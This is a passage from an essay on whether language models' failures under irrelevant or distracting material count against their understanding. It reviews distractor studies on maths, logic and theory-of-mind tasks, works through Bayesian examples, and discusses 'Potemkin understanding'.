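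The method removes the problem of answer format, but the wording caused another problem. The table shows how often the largest version of OLMo 2, whose training data is public, favoured the right place before anyone trained it to follow instructions.

| | "Ed thinks the keys are in the" | "Ed goes to get the keys from the" |
|---|---|---|
| Ed didn't see the move (right answer: hall) | 98% | 83% |
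| Ed saw the move (right answer: study) | 35% | 75% |

When Ed has watched Seana move the keys, it is easy to tell where he thinks they are. Yet when the story's last sentence used "thinks", the model usually chose the hall. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that writers often use "thinks" about people who are mistaken, so the word pushes the model towards the answer that Ed is mistaken, whatever happens in the story. In a smaller version of OLMo 2, they isolated the difference the word made to the network's internal activity and added it while the model processed stories with "goes". The model then did better when Ed hadn't seen the move and worse when he had, which is good evidence that the word itself was having this effect.

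If "thinks" distracted the model, its 35% may understate what it knows. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) reports that people show a bias in the same direction, and nobody concludes from this that people don't understand beliefs. But if "thinks" pushed the model towards the hall when that was wrong, it presumably did the same when that was right, so some of the 98% is also due to the word. Without "thinks", the model's average over the two kinds of story rises from 67% to 79%, while its best score falls by 15 points.

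Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude only that a learnt association can help or hinder the models' grasp of beliefs, not that the models lack any genuine grasp of them. They didn't ask the models any questions, so their experiment can't show how much worse a model does when it has to answer in a set format.

### Is there anything in a language model to excuse?

The linguist Roni Katzir rejects this line of defence. He argued in 2023 that language models' behaviour directly reflects their competence, and that "when they fail it is their competence that is at fault", as Hu and Levy quote him. Hu and Levy take his reason to be that a model's network and the text so far completely determine the probabilities it gives to the next word. A person who gets lost in the sentence about Jay's son Ross can try again with a pencil, but Katzir thought that extra time and resources would not help a language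 model.

Part of this argument is strong. When we excuse a person's mistake, we usually have some idea of what interfered with which ability, such as noise with reading or a full memory with grammar. It is less obvious how to divide a neural network into a part that holds the knowledge and a part that caused the error. A model also receives an irrelevant sentence in the same way as the rest of the question, whereas noise from roadworks is not part of an exam paper. If the capacity we are testing includes working out which parts of a problem matter, being misled by an irrelevant part is a failure of that capacity.

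But Katzir's claim about time and resources has not held up. The lamp sentence is a small counterexample, since the same network went from a wrong answer to a right one when given more steps. Hu and Levy make a similar point about models that write out their reasoning before answering. They propose that a model's competence is the information in its probabilities for whole sentences, and its performance is what it does when asked a question. The two can differ even when both are completely determined.

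Katzir could reply that a model with more steps is a different system, and that the original is as incompetent as before. This depends partly on what we choose to call the system. In the claim "S understands T", S could be a model that must answer at once or the same model with time to work. A failure by the model that must answer at once is good evidence about that system, but people are wrong to conclude from it that language models in general can't do the task.

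### When is the excuse fair?

A more practical worry is that any failure can be excused this way. If every success is taken to show competence and every failure is blamed on interference, no result can count against the claim that the system understands. Linguists face a similar problem, because a theory of what speakers know is hard to refute if its defender can attribute every apparent counterexample to memory or carelessness. Ramchand (2025), who defends Chomsky's tradition, urges its followers to develop a theory of how competence is linked to performance, because their claim to explain language depends on it.

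People who deny that machines understand can misuse the distinction just as easily. In *Language Models as Models of Language*, Millière (2024) notes that some have used it to dismiss language models as irrelevant to linguistic theory. They argue that a model captures only how people use language, not the knowledge underlying that use. Millière thinks this verdict may be premature. If someone dismisses every success as "mere performance", no result can prove them wrong either.

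Millière and Rathkopf suggest asking whether a failure came from the parts of the system that produce its successes or from some other part. They think the most direct way to find out is to look inside the system, but that is often impossible. An examiner who hears about the roadworks can use three ordinary checks instead of scanning the student's brain, and these checks also work for machines.

1. **There is evidence for the obstacle apart from the failure.** If the only sign that a student was distracted is the bad mark, "distracted" is just another word for having done badly. Other people should have heard the drilling. It helps if someone named the obstacle before seeing the results.
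2. **Performance recovers when the obstacle goes.** The student should pass a comparable exam in a quiet room. This was the check that the excuse about Nim's vocal tract failed.
3. **The obstacle also does harm elsewhere.** Drilling that is loud enough to ruin a chemistry exam should lower marks in the history exam next door. If it affects only the one topic that the student is suspected of not knowing, the likelier explanation is that the student doesn't know it.

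The excuse for the lamp sentence passes all of them. The experimenters set the number of steps, so they don't have to infer it from the mistake. When they raised it, the model gave the right answer. Raising it also improved the model's scores on other reasoning tests, which is more persuasive than a single sentence with two possible answers.

"Thinks" is a weaker excuse. There is good independent evidence of its effect, because the researchers changed only that word in the story. Removing it restores some of the lost performance but also takes away some of the successes. The experiment doesn't show whether the word disturbs the model outside stories about beliefs.

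Checking for recovery takes care, because help can do more than remove an obstacle. In one comparison, people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with clauses nested inside one another. Millière and Rathkopf report that the researcher Andrew Lampinen noticed the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When he gave the models a few examples, they did as well as the people or better. This made the comparison fairer, but the examples might have taught the models the pattern as well as explained the task. Similarly, if a student fails an exam during roadworks and passes a second one after a week with a tutor, the pass doesn't show that the roadworks caused the failure. It is therefore safest to give help that would be useless to someone without the capacity.

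The check for harm elsewhere is the least strict of the three, because some real obstacles affect only a narrow range of tasks. Millière and Rathkopf mention bilingual children who do badly on a vocabulary test in one language because words from the other interfere. That interference would not affect their arithmetic. When an obstacle is narrow, the other two checks have to provide stronger evidence.

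Researchers disagree about whether language models can reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that models did well at puzzles in which one string of letters changes into another and the solver must change a new string in the same way. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found that the models did worse when the alphabet was shuffled, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet forces a model to count positions, which models do badly without a tool such as a program they can run. This explanation has independent support, because models also count badly in tasks that don't involve analogies. Whether it is right depends on whether a model with such a tool can solve the shuffled puzzles.

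### How much does a distracted answer count?

Even when distraction is a fair excuse for a wrong answer, the answer is usually still some evidence of a lack of understanding. The strength of that evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, and we can use some invented numbers to illustrate how much it can vary.

Suppose an examiner thinks it exactly as likely as not that a system understands a subject. In quiet conditions, a system that understands fails the test 5% of the time. One that doesn't understand fails 70% of the time and gets through on a shortcut the other 30%. Because the odds were even to begin with, the probability that a system understands, after it fails, is simply

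0.05 / (0.05 + 0.70) ≈ 0.07

One failure has taken the examiner from 50% to about 7%.

Now add a distraction that makes a system with understanding fail 30% of the time. Suppose it has no effect on the other system, which still fails 70% of the time. That is quite possible, since a student who always ticks the longest answer can do so just as well beside roadworks. After a failure, the probability of understanding is

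0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70) = 0.30

The excuse makes a real difference, but the failure still counts against the system.

A distraction can also interfere with the shortcut. Someone might rewrite the test so that the longest answer is usually wrong, and the long wrong answers tempt everybody a little. Suppose that a system with understanding still fails 30% of the time, while one without it now fails 95% of the time. If a system passes under these conditions, the probability that it understands is

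0.70 / (0.70 + 0.05) ≈ 0.93

A pass in quiet conditions would have raised the probability that the system understands only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.30), or 76%. The pass under distraction is better evidence, even though the distraction made the test harder for a system that understands.

| Conditions | Fails if it understands | Fails if it doesn't | Probability of understanding after a failure | After a pass |
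|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 5% | 70% | 7% | 76% |
| Distraction, shortcut still works | 30% | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| Distraction that breaks the shortcut | 30% | 95% | 24% | 93% |

So the rule that answers given under distraction shouldn't count is wrong for both failures and successes. A distraction that doesn't affect the shortcut makes both outcomes less informative, but one that stops the shortcut from working makes a pass much more informative. An examiner who ignored that pass because of the distraction would lose the best evidence in the table.

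An excuse that the examiner doubts barely raises the probability that the system understands. Suppose, using the same numbers, that only the system's defenders report the distraction, and the examiner thinks there is a one in ten chance that it happened. A system with understanding would fail with probability 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.30, or 0.075. If a system without understanding fails 70% of the time whether or not it is distracted, the probability of understanding after a failure is about 10%, compared with 7% for a failure with no excuse. It would rise to 30% only if the defenders showed that the distraction was real.

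Repeated failures under distraction are stronger evidence against understanding than a single one. If a system fails three separate tests, each with a different distraction that leaves the shortcut working, the ratio of 0.30 / 0.70 applies three times, and the probability of understanding drops to about 7%, the same as after a single failure in quiet conditions. This calculation assumes that the failures are independent, which they would not be if all three tests took place in the same room beside the same drill.

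An answer given under distraction is worthless as evidence about understanding only if the distraction makes that answer equally likely from a system that understands and one that doesn't. If drilling during an exam were so violent that nobody could read the questions, the examiner would learn nothing from the failures and should attribute any passes to luck.

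## How well do language models reason when irrelevant material is added?

A researcher can distract a language model by adding an irrelevant sentence to a question. This is easier to study than how noise outside an exam room affects students, because the researcher knows exactly what the distraction was and can ask the same question again without it.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, used a problem about picking fruit. Without the distractor, it goes roughly like this:

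> Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday. How many kiwis does he have?

In one arithmetic problem, someone picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and 88 on Sunday, for a total of 190. A second version adds that five of Sunday's kiwis "were a bit smaller than average". Their size doesn't affect the count, so the answer is still 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

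One wrong answer could have many causes, so researchers test a model on a large set of problems, each with and without a distractor. The correct working is the same in both versions, so any difference in accuracy that is too large to be chance measures the distractor's effect. Accuracy on the plain versions also matters, because if a model can't solve a problem without the distractor, its failure with the distractor isn't evidence of distraction.

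### Early results on school mathematics

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) took problems from GSM8K, a popular collection of about 8,000 school maths questions, and added an irrelevant sentence to each. One model's accuracy fell from 95.0% to 72.4%, then rose to 77.8% when they told it that it could ignore irrelevant information. Asking the same question several times and taking the most common answer also helped.

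Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of whom worked at Apple, drew a stronger conclusion. They tested whether high scores on GSM8K reflected reasoning, since models might have seen the questions during training. They turned 100 of the problems into templates, generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers, and tested 25 models. Changing the names affected accuracy slightly, and changing the numbers affected it more. The researchers also added clauses that did affect the answer. With two extra clauses, the accuracy of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, fell from 81% to 38%, while OpenAI's o1-preview stayed at about 93%.

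Irrelevant clauses like the one about small kiwis did much more damage to the strongest models.

| Model | Plain problems | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues noticed that models tended to turn statements into operations even when the statements were irrelevant. For example, the models usually multiplied when a problem mentioned a discount. The researchers suggested that the models were copying steps from similar problems in their training data instead of reasoning logically, and questioned whether the models understood the mathematical concepts.

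Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations*, challenged Mirzadeh and colleagues' statistics. Phi-3.5-mini, for instance, scored 88% on the 100 original problems and averaged 82% on the new versions. Mirzadeh and colleagues' significance test treated the 88% as exact, but a model that gets 82% of such problems right in the long run will often score 4 points higher or lower on any particular hundred. Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that extensive statistical testing would add little to their main argument, but conceded that the drops are not significant on their critics' assumptions. The objection is a serious problem for their claims about new names and numbers, but chance can't explain GPT-4o's 32-point drop when they added an irrelevant clause.

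### Were the kiwi questions fair?

A more damaging criticism is that a sensible reader might think the added clauses are relevant, since there seems to be no other reason to mention the five small kiwis. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a new version of the test designed to address this possibility.

Apple had not released the questions with irrelevant clauses, so Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one distractor for each problem in the new test, which produced 945 usable questions. On these, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had almost exactly the drop that Mirzadeh and colleagues had found. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, then kept only the 117 questions in which the distractor was truly irrelevant. On those, the models lost at most 2 points, which could easily be chance.

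GPT-4o was the version current in 2024, and its large drop nearly disappeared when the questions changed. Better questions, and not only better models, must therefore account for a good part of the difference. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* concludes that the models reasonably treated the added information as possibly relevant.

That conclusion depends on a questionable filter. Claude Opus 4.6 also judged the questions and often disagreed with GPT-5.5, with one model keeping 12% and the other 36%. GPT-5.5 rejected a clause saying that some goods had been on sale for €12 each last month, on the grounds that either price might be valid. Most people paying today would ignore last month's price. If GPT-5.5 calls a clause ambiguous whenever it is likely to mislead a model, removing those clauses will make the drop disappear even if the questions were fair. Human judges would have been a better check.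 The 117 remaining questions are also too few to rule out a drop of a few points.

Some of Mirzadeh and colleagues' examples are fairer than others. In one, the task is to work out how much more ten loaves of sourdough cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The answer is $60, but o1-mini and o1-preview both left out the donated items and answered $39. That reading is understandable, since the comparison is conditional on the donation. In another, Liam buys school supplies, and the task is to work out what he should pay "now", given that inflation has raised prices and they were 10% lower last year. The supplies come to $291, but o1-preview took 10% off everything and answered $261.90. That is what Liam would have paid last year, and it is hard to see it as a reasonable interpretation of the question.

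So the original 32-point drop probably reflects both real mistakes and defensible readings of odd questions. Nobody outside Apple can tell how much each contributed without seeing the questions.

### Does it matter what the irrelevant material is?

A clause about small kiwis could plausibly belong to the problem. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) also tested plainly unrelated material. They used 11 sets of tasks and seven *reasoning models*, which write out long working before they answer. Each model was given every problem in four ways: by itself, with a randomly chosen document, with a random conversation between a user and a chatbot, and with a near-match, which is a passage that another language model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it.

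The table shows some of the scores for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did best on the plain tasks.

| Task | Plain | Random document | Random chat | Near-match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| Graduate-level science | 84.4 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
| Questions that need several documents | 84.0 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 33.0 |
| Retail customer service | 74.8 | 70.4 | 40.0 | 25.2 |
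| Average over all 11 sets | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |

Lee and colleagues report that scores drop by up to 80% in state-of-the-art models, but that figure comes from a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and depends on how they average the scores. They use the harmonic mean, which weights low scores heavily, and this model's score on the retail tasks fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The ordinary average of its 11 scores falls from 48 to 27, a drop of about 45%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, near-matches cause a drop of 38% in the harmonic mean and 29% in the ordinary average.

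These are still large losses, but they vary a lot between tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro did nearly as well at competition mathematics with any of the distractors as without them. It did much worse when it had to find the answer in a set of documents that included a near-match. A person relying on the same documents might also trust the wrong one, depending on its contents. The random document lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's science score by about 12 points, which is harder to excuse, because we would expect a student to put aside an unrelated page stapled to a chemistry exam.

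A controlled experiment with logic puzzles gave much more encouraging results. Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, gave 16 models a chain of four rules: if A then B, if B then C, if C then D, and if D then E. The models were also told that A was true and had to say whether E was true. The puzzles used random meaningless names instead of letters and included up to 128 irrelevant rules. At least six models still scored 100% with 128 irrelevant rules, while deepseek-r1:14b fell to 65% with 64 irrelevant rules. Each level had only 20 puzzles, so 65% means 13 correct answers, and the model's long-run accuracy could be anywhere from about 43% to 82%.

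The correct answer to every one of these puzzles was "True", so a program that always answered "True" would also have scored 100% without reading the rules. In another test, Islam and colleagues added a statement that contradicted one step of the chain, and counted only "Indeterminate" as correct. Two of the models with perfect scores, Mistral Small 3.2 and Gemma 3 27B, then scored about 0%, so their success with irrelevant rules is poor evidence that they had followed the chain. The evidence is better for OpenAI's gpt-oss:20b, which answered correctly every time with 128 irrelevant rules added. It also answered "Indeterminate" to 72.5% of the contradictory puzzles, even though nobody had told it to use that answer for contradictions.

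If gpt-oss:20b really was ignoring the extra rules, the amount of irrelevant material can't be the whole problem. The extra rules in these puzzles are easy to recognise as irrelevant because they share no names with the chain. Lee and colleagues found that models became less accurate and wrote more working as distractors became more similar to the question. Longer distractors did not make them write more. Similarity seems to have mattered because the models kept checking whether the distractor was useful.

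Related material can even help. In one example from *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B had to complete "In Argentina, people speak the language of", and its most likely continuations included "love" and "football". When the prompt first included the fact that people in Russia mainly speak Russian, the most likely continuation was "Spanish". The added fact shows that the sentence needs the name of a language, without giving the answer.

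### Does more reasoning help?

The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning models resist distraction better than other models. We might expect them to, since a person who misreads a question will often notice on a second reading.

Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar (2026), in *†DAGGER*, tested language models on Bengali versions of two collections of maths problems, with three kinds of distractor added. If a problem asked how many mangoes Rina had, the added sentences might give the number her brother had, the weight of her mangoes, or the number she had planned to buy before changing her mind. GPT-4.1 and a native Bengali speaker with mathematical training checked that none of the sentences changed the answer.

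| Model | First collection, plain | With distractors | Second collection, plain | With distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B (reasoning) | 88.0% | 70.5% | 81.1% | 66.9% |
| Qwen 3 4B (reasoning) | 82.8% | 62.9% | 78.2% | 63.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.8% | 54.3% | 72.3% | 48.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 38.4% | 13.7% | 53.7% | 13.0% |

When distractors were added, the two reasoning models lost between 14 and 20 points, while ordinary models lost up to 41. The reasoning models also wrote almost twice as much, presumably in part because they were considering the irrelevant numbers. These were small models that had probably seen relatively little mathematics in Bengali, the language of the problems. The problems had 2.7 distractors on average, more than the one about kiwis.

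Irrelevant details in images reduced the accuracy of reasoning models more than that of similar models without the extra training. In *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) added a true but irrelevant detail to each of 506 images, and people checked that the right answer to the question about each image hadn't changed. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 83.6%, while its reasoning version's fell from 85.0% to 81.0%. An older model, Qwen2.5-VL, lost 6.3 points, and five reasoning models that other developers had built from it lost between 8.1 and 12.8 points.

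Five of these six comparisons share a base model, so they aren't independent, and the smallest gap is only about nine images. But when Sun and colleagues made images harder to see, for example by blurring them, the reasoning models held up about as well as their base models. This suggests that the reasoning models' extra losses came from how they used the details they saw. In their wrong answers, the models often mentioned the irrelevant detail and treated it as evidence.

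Lee and colleagues found something similar when they gave models tools such as a calculator and a search program. The tools improved scores on plain tasks, but when irrelevant material was added, models with tools did worse than models without them. The researchers suggest that an early mistake about what is relevant can carry over into later steps. Extra steps give a model more opportunities to build on such a mistake as well as to notice it.

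Stronger models' scores seem to fall less when irrelevant material is added, though not always. On the edited images, GPT-4o's score fell from 76.7% to 69.2%, and the newer GPT-5's fell from 81.6% to 78.1%. The strongest model in the text experiments was Claude Opus 4.6. Companies have since released more capable models that none of these experiments included, so the results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

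### Three explanations of a drop

People who report these drops usually have one of three explanations in mind.

- **No grasp of the problem.** The model has learnt that words such as "smaller" usually go with subtraction. It solves plain problems by matching them to familiar patterns, and the added clause triggers the wrong pattern.
- **A reasonable assumption.** The model could solve the problem but takes the clause to be there for a reason, as people often do in conversation.
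- **A failure to select.** The model could solve the problem and has no good reason to use the clause, but uses it anyway or loses track because of it.

The most direct way to test whether the model is reasonably assuming that everything in a problem is relevant is to tell it that some of the material may not be. If the assumption were the only cause of the drop, the drop should mostly disappear. When Shi and colleagues tried this, the model recovered 5.4 of the 22.6 points it had lost, about a quarter. So the assumption may have contributed, but the model still made most of its extra mistakes after being told it could ignore irrelevant material. The model is old, so it would be useful to repeat the experiment with current ones.

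Mirzadeh and colleagues also showed models eight solved versions of the same problem, with different numbers and no irrelevant clause, and then asked them to solve a version with one. A model that merely copied patterns should have found this easy, because copying the steps from the examples would give the right answer. The examples greatly helped some models that were worse at plain problems, but didn't help those that were good at them. After eight versions without the clause, a reader might think it had been added for a purpose. The results are roughly what we would expect if the stronger models tried to use the clause and the weaker ones copied the examples.

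The researchers then gave the models eight solved examples of *different* problems, each with an irrelevant clause that the solution ignored. These examples should have corrected any assumption that every clause matters, but Llama 3 8B did no better than before and Phi-3 did slightly worse. At least for these two small models, then, a reasonable assumption that every clause matters is not a convincing explanation for the errors.

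The effect of random material also counts against this explanation, since nobody has a good reason to think that an unrelated document will help with a science question. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, irrelevant sentences and even random pieces of text slightly lowered the internal score that most models gave the right answer. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that irrelevant material made models worse at arithmetic as well as at choosing which steps to take. A mistake about which details matter could explain the wrong steps, but it shouldn't make the arithmetic worse.

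If models struggle to select relevant information, they should improve when they have to decide explicitly what is relevant. Al Nazi and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B to lay out each problem as a diagram of quantities and calculations, and to mark every quantity that wasn't needed. A separate program then did the calculations. Without extra training, this raised the model's accuracy on the second collection with distractors from 49% to 61%, but lowered it from 54% to 48% on the first. After training to produce such diagrams, the model scored 67% and 64% respectively. The training problems had no added distractors, so the model can't have just learnt to recognise the ones in the tests. But the program also removed arithmetic mistakes, and training may have improved the model's mathematics generally, so we can't credit the whole gain to better selection.

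Lee and colleagues tried to train selection directly. In some runs they rewarded models only for right answers, and in others also for picking out the helpful part of the material. On near-matches, the additional reward raised the average scores of three models by about 2 points each. This modestly supports the selection explanation. Yang and colleagues found that training models with strong distractors also helped on problems unlike those in the training set, which again suggests that models can learn something general about what to ignore.

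Lee and colleagues also tested a small model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, on simple problems with irrelevant statistics added, and measured how much weight it gave each earlier piece of text when producing the next one. It gave the statistics much more weight when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. This is consistent with a failure to select the relevant information but doesn't prove it, because a model that wrongly classified the statistics as relevant would probably give them extra weight too.

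Different explanations probably apply to different models. GPT-4o solved 95% of school problems with unfamiliar names and numbers and still did well when plainly irrelevant clauses were added, so it is hard to argue that it had no understanding of those problems. The case against Qwen 2.5 3B is much stronger. It solved only about half of the problems in one collection without distractors, and it failed three quarters of those when distractors were added.

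Failing to ignore irrelevant material counts against some claims of understanding more than others. A bookkeeper who adds up receipts correctly but keeps including personal purchases, even after someone has explained the rules, understands addition but perhaps not business expenses. Most ordinary uses of arithmetic require judging what to count, so a model that can't do this understands less than its scores on problems without irrelevant material suggest.

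### What would people do?

A drop in accuracy counts against understanding only if people who understand the problems would show a smaller drop. Mirzadeh and colleagues expect that the scores of a schoolchild with a real understanding of mathematics wouldn't vary as much as the models' did when only the names changed. They may be right, but they didn't test this expectation on any schoolchildren.

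Shi and colleagues cite three psychology studies in which irrelevant information made some children, and even some adults, less accurate at solving problems. Those studies used different problems, so we can't infer from them whether a loss of 15 or 30 points on questions like the one about kiwis would be unusual for people. The people who checked the Bengali problems and the edited images aren't a fair comparison either, because they knew there was something irrelevant to look for.

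The human result matters because a wrong answer is weaker evidence of a lack of understanding if people who understand often give it too, as with the exam beside the roadworks. Many pupils who understand the kiwi problem might still answer 185, perhaps because their textbooks never include unnecessary numbers.

Li, Zhang and colleagues built pairs of everyday questions around the car-wash problem, which allow a rare comparison between a model and people on the same material. Claude Opus 4.6 was nearly twice as likely as human raters to apply a requirement that no longer held. Because the raters also made this mistake, comparing the model with a perfect score would exaggerate its failure.

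## Must understanding hold up under every change of wording and setting?

A clause about small kiwis should not change a total, but sending someone to the car wash for a gift card should change the right answer from "drive" to "walk". Someone who understands these problems can tell which changes matter. This suggests a condition on understanding, that correct answers should stay the same unless a change matters. *Robustness* is the degree to which performance stays correct under changes that should not matter, and the strictest version of the condition requires it to stay correct under all of them.

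### Why robustness seems to matter

According to Chen and colleagues, the philosopher James Woodward traces understanding to the ability to answer "What if things had been different?" questions. Someone who understands kettles knows that a full one takes longer to boil, that an unplugged one won't boil at all, and that painting it red changes nothing. Someone who has only learnt that kettles take three minutes will also get the question about paint right, because paint doesn't change the answer. A program that never changes its answer is robust to irrelevant changes, so a good test must also include changes that matter.

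The Science News article *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests* describes an older test of this sort. A tree crashes through a roof in a storm, and the owner has to get "it" removed in one version and repaired in the other. Changing that word switches "it" from the tree to the roof. But people often write about removing trees and repairing roofs, so a model might get both versions right from word associations. Even a change that reverses the correct answer is a poor test if it also reverses the answer that a shortcut like this would give.

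Wheeler's *Plastic Machines* gives a broader reason to expect robustness. Ordinary life takes people through an open-ended series of situations, and most of the time they respond to whatever is relevant in each. A guest telling a story at dinner breaks off when the smoke alarm sounds, but not when the fridge starts humming. Wheeler thinks this responsiveness is what would be difficult to achieve in a machine, whereas Turing treated the objection that no machine could have "as much diversity of behaviour as a man" as only a complaint about storage.

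A machine that could do this might have a separate mechanism for each kind of situation, but Descartes thought that no real machine could hold enough of them. It might instead be a general reasoner with a vast store of knowledge. It would then have to find the few items that matter at the moment, a difficulty known as the *frame problem*. Its designers could add rules of thumb for picking out what is relevant, but the machine would then need to work out which rules were relevant, and so on without end.

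Special-purpose mechanisms can work well within one setting. Wheeler describes a simple simulated robot that moves among power sources and traps. Its sensors act directly on its wheels, so it never has to work out what situation it is in. This design doesn't explain how a machine could switch between settings that nobody listed in advance, which he considers the harder part of the problem.

Wheeler wrote before today's language models existed, and the range of subjects they can discuss makes such a machine seem much less remote than he suggested, though he never claimed it was impossible. His argument still explains why success in one setting is weak evidence, since a special-purpose mechanism could produce it. But the argument supports only a modest requirement, because he treats flexibility as necessary but not sufficient for thought and says people have it only "most of the time".

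### Sam and the bag of popcorn

*Theory of mind* is the ability to track what others believe, want and know. In 2023 Michal Kosinski gave language models written versions of the tests that psychologists use with children. He concluded that the best of them, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, did about as well as nine-year-olds. One story goes roughly like this:

> A bag contains popcorn and no chocolate, but its label reads "chocolate". Sam comes across the bag for the first time. She can't see into it. She reads the label.

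Asked to continue a sentence about Sam, "She believes that the bag is full of", GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%. When the sentence was about what Sam would see on opening the bag, it gave "popcorn" a probability of 100%. The model seemed to distinguish what was in the bag from what Sam would think was in it.

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, altered the story:

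> A bag contains popcorn and no chocolate, but its label reads "chocolate". The bag is clear plastic, so anyone can see what it holds. Sam comes across the bag for the first time. She reads the label.

Sam should now believe that the bag contains popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" 95%. Other alterations had equally little effect.

| Version of the story | Probability of "chocolate" |
|---|---|
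| Original, where "chocolate" is right | 99% |
| The bag is clear plastic | 95% |
| Sam can't read | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her that it holds popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

GPT-3.5 did better with a different sentence about the clear bag, which said that Sam was delighted to find it and loved eating what it held. It gave "popcorn" a probability of 58% and "chocolate" 36%. Ullman had first reported that it got this one wrong too. As far as he could tell, an extra space he had typed before "Sam finds the bag" had made "chocolate" the likelier answer. Sam's beliefs can't depend on an extra space, so this accident is better evidence of fragility than some of the planned alterations.

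Kosinski also used a story in which John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark then moves the cat to a box. GPT-3.5 correctly said that John thinks the cat is in the basket. When Ullman asked where *Mark* thinks it is, GPT-3.5 gave "basket" a probability of 99%, although Mark had moved the cat himself. Ullman suggests that a model might learn from many such stories that people look for things in the wrong place.

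He argues that failures like these should count for more than their number suggests. In his example, a machine answers 100 questions such as 5 × 5 correctly and then fails completely on 213 × 261. We shouldn't conclude that it has 99% of an understanding of multiplication, because it may have memorised the easy answers. The example is persuasive, but most people would also get 213 × 261 wrong in their heads, and we credit them with understanding because they can work it out on paper. The machine's failure is therefore strong evidence against understanding only if it had the equivalent of paper.

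Ullman doesn't describe every alteration he tried, so his examples can't show how often GPT-3.5 failed. A system that handled 95% of alterations correctly would still have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of failing at least one of 20. It is more telling that the probability of "chocolate" barely changed when Sam's knowledge changed completely from one version to the next.

Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the clear-bag story a little at a time. They found that models often did badly because they missed the common-sense inference that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. A model might miss this and still be able to track beliefs, as might a person who had never seen cellophane. But this explanation doesn't apply to the version in which Sam filled the bag herself, because that version requires no knowledge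 of plastic.

GPT-3.5 is now a historical example. In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues gave GPT-4 a wide range of theory-of-mind tests. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and beat them on irony, but that the tests were probably in GPT-4's training data. It also describes an experiment in which large models such as GPT-4 passed a test based on a standard story about what one character thinks another thinks, but did not always pass when the story was reworded.

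Researchers have since changed the task as well as the wording. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) uses a persuasion task with several steps, which departs further from the familiar stories than changing the label on a bag does. In 2026, Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that the word "thinks" could still mislead a model in the stories about Ed's keys. None of this shows how the strongest models of late 2026 would do on Ullman's stories. A pass would now be weak evidence of understanding anyway, because the stories have been public since 2023.

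### Potemkin understanding

Testers can also vary a question by asking for a different use of the same idea. GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but when it had to use the scheme, it produced words that didn't rhyme. When asked whether those words rhymed, it correctly answered that they didn't. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) named this sort of failure after the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

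They begin by asking why exams work on people. Nobody could ask every possible question about haikus, but people misunderstand haikus in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the lines have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to reveal the mistake.

Mancoridis and colleagues put this formally. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that marks every possible example or definition x as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f\*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people can have. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions S for which the following holds:

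if f is in F_h, and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

A person who answers every keystone question correctly has the correct interpretation of the concept. But a language model's interpretation may lie outside F_h, the set of human interpretations, and the model can then answer every keystone question correctly and still misunderstand the concept. In that case, an exam designed around human misunderstandings would not be a valid test of the model.

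To measure how often this happens, they tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The keystones were definitions, which the models gave correctly 94.2% of the time. The models then had to use the concepts in three ways. The "potemkin rates" below include only concepts that a model had defined correctly.

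| Task | Example | Potemkin rate |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an example | Is this pair of words a slant rhyme? | 0.55 |
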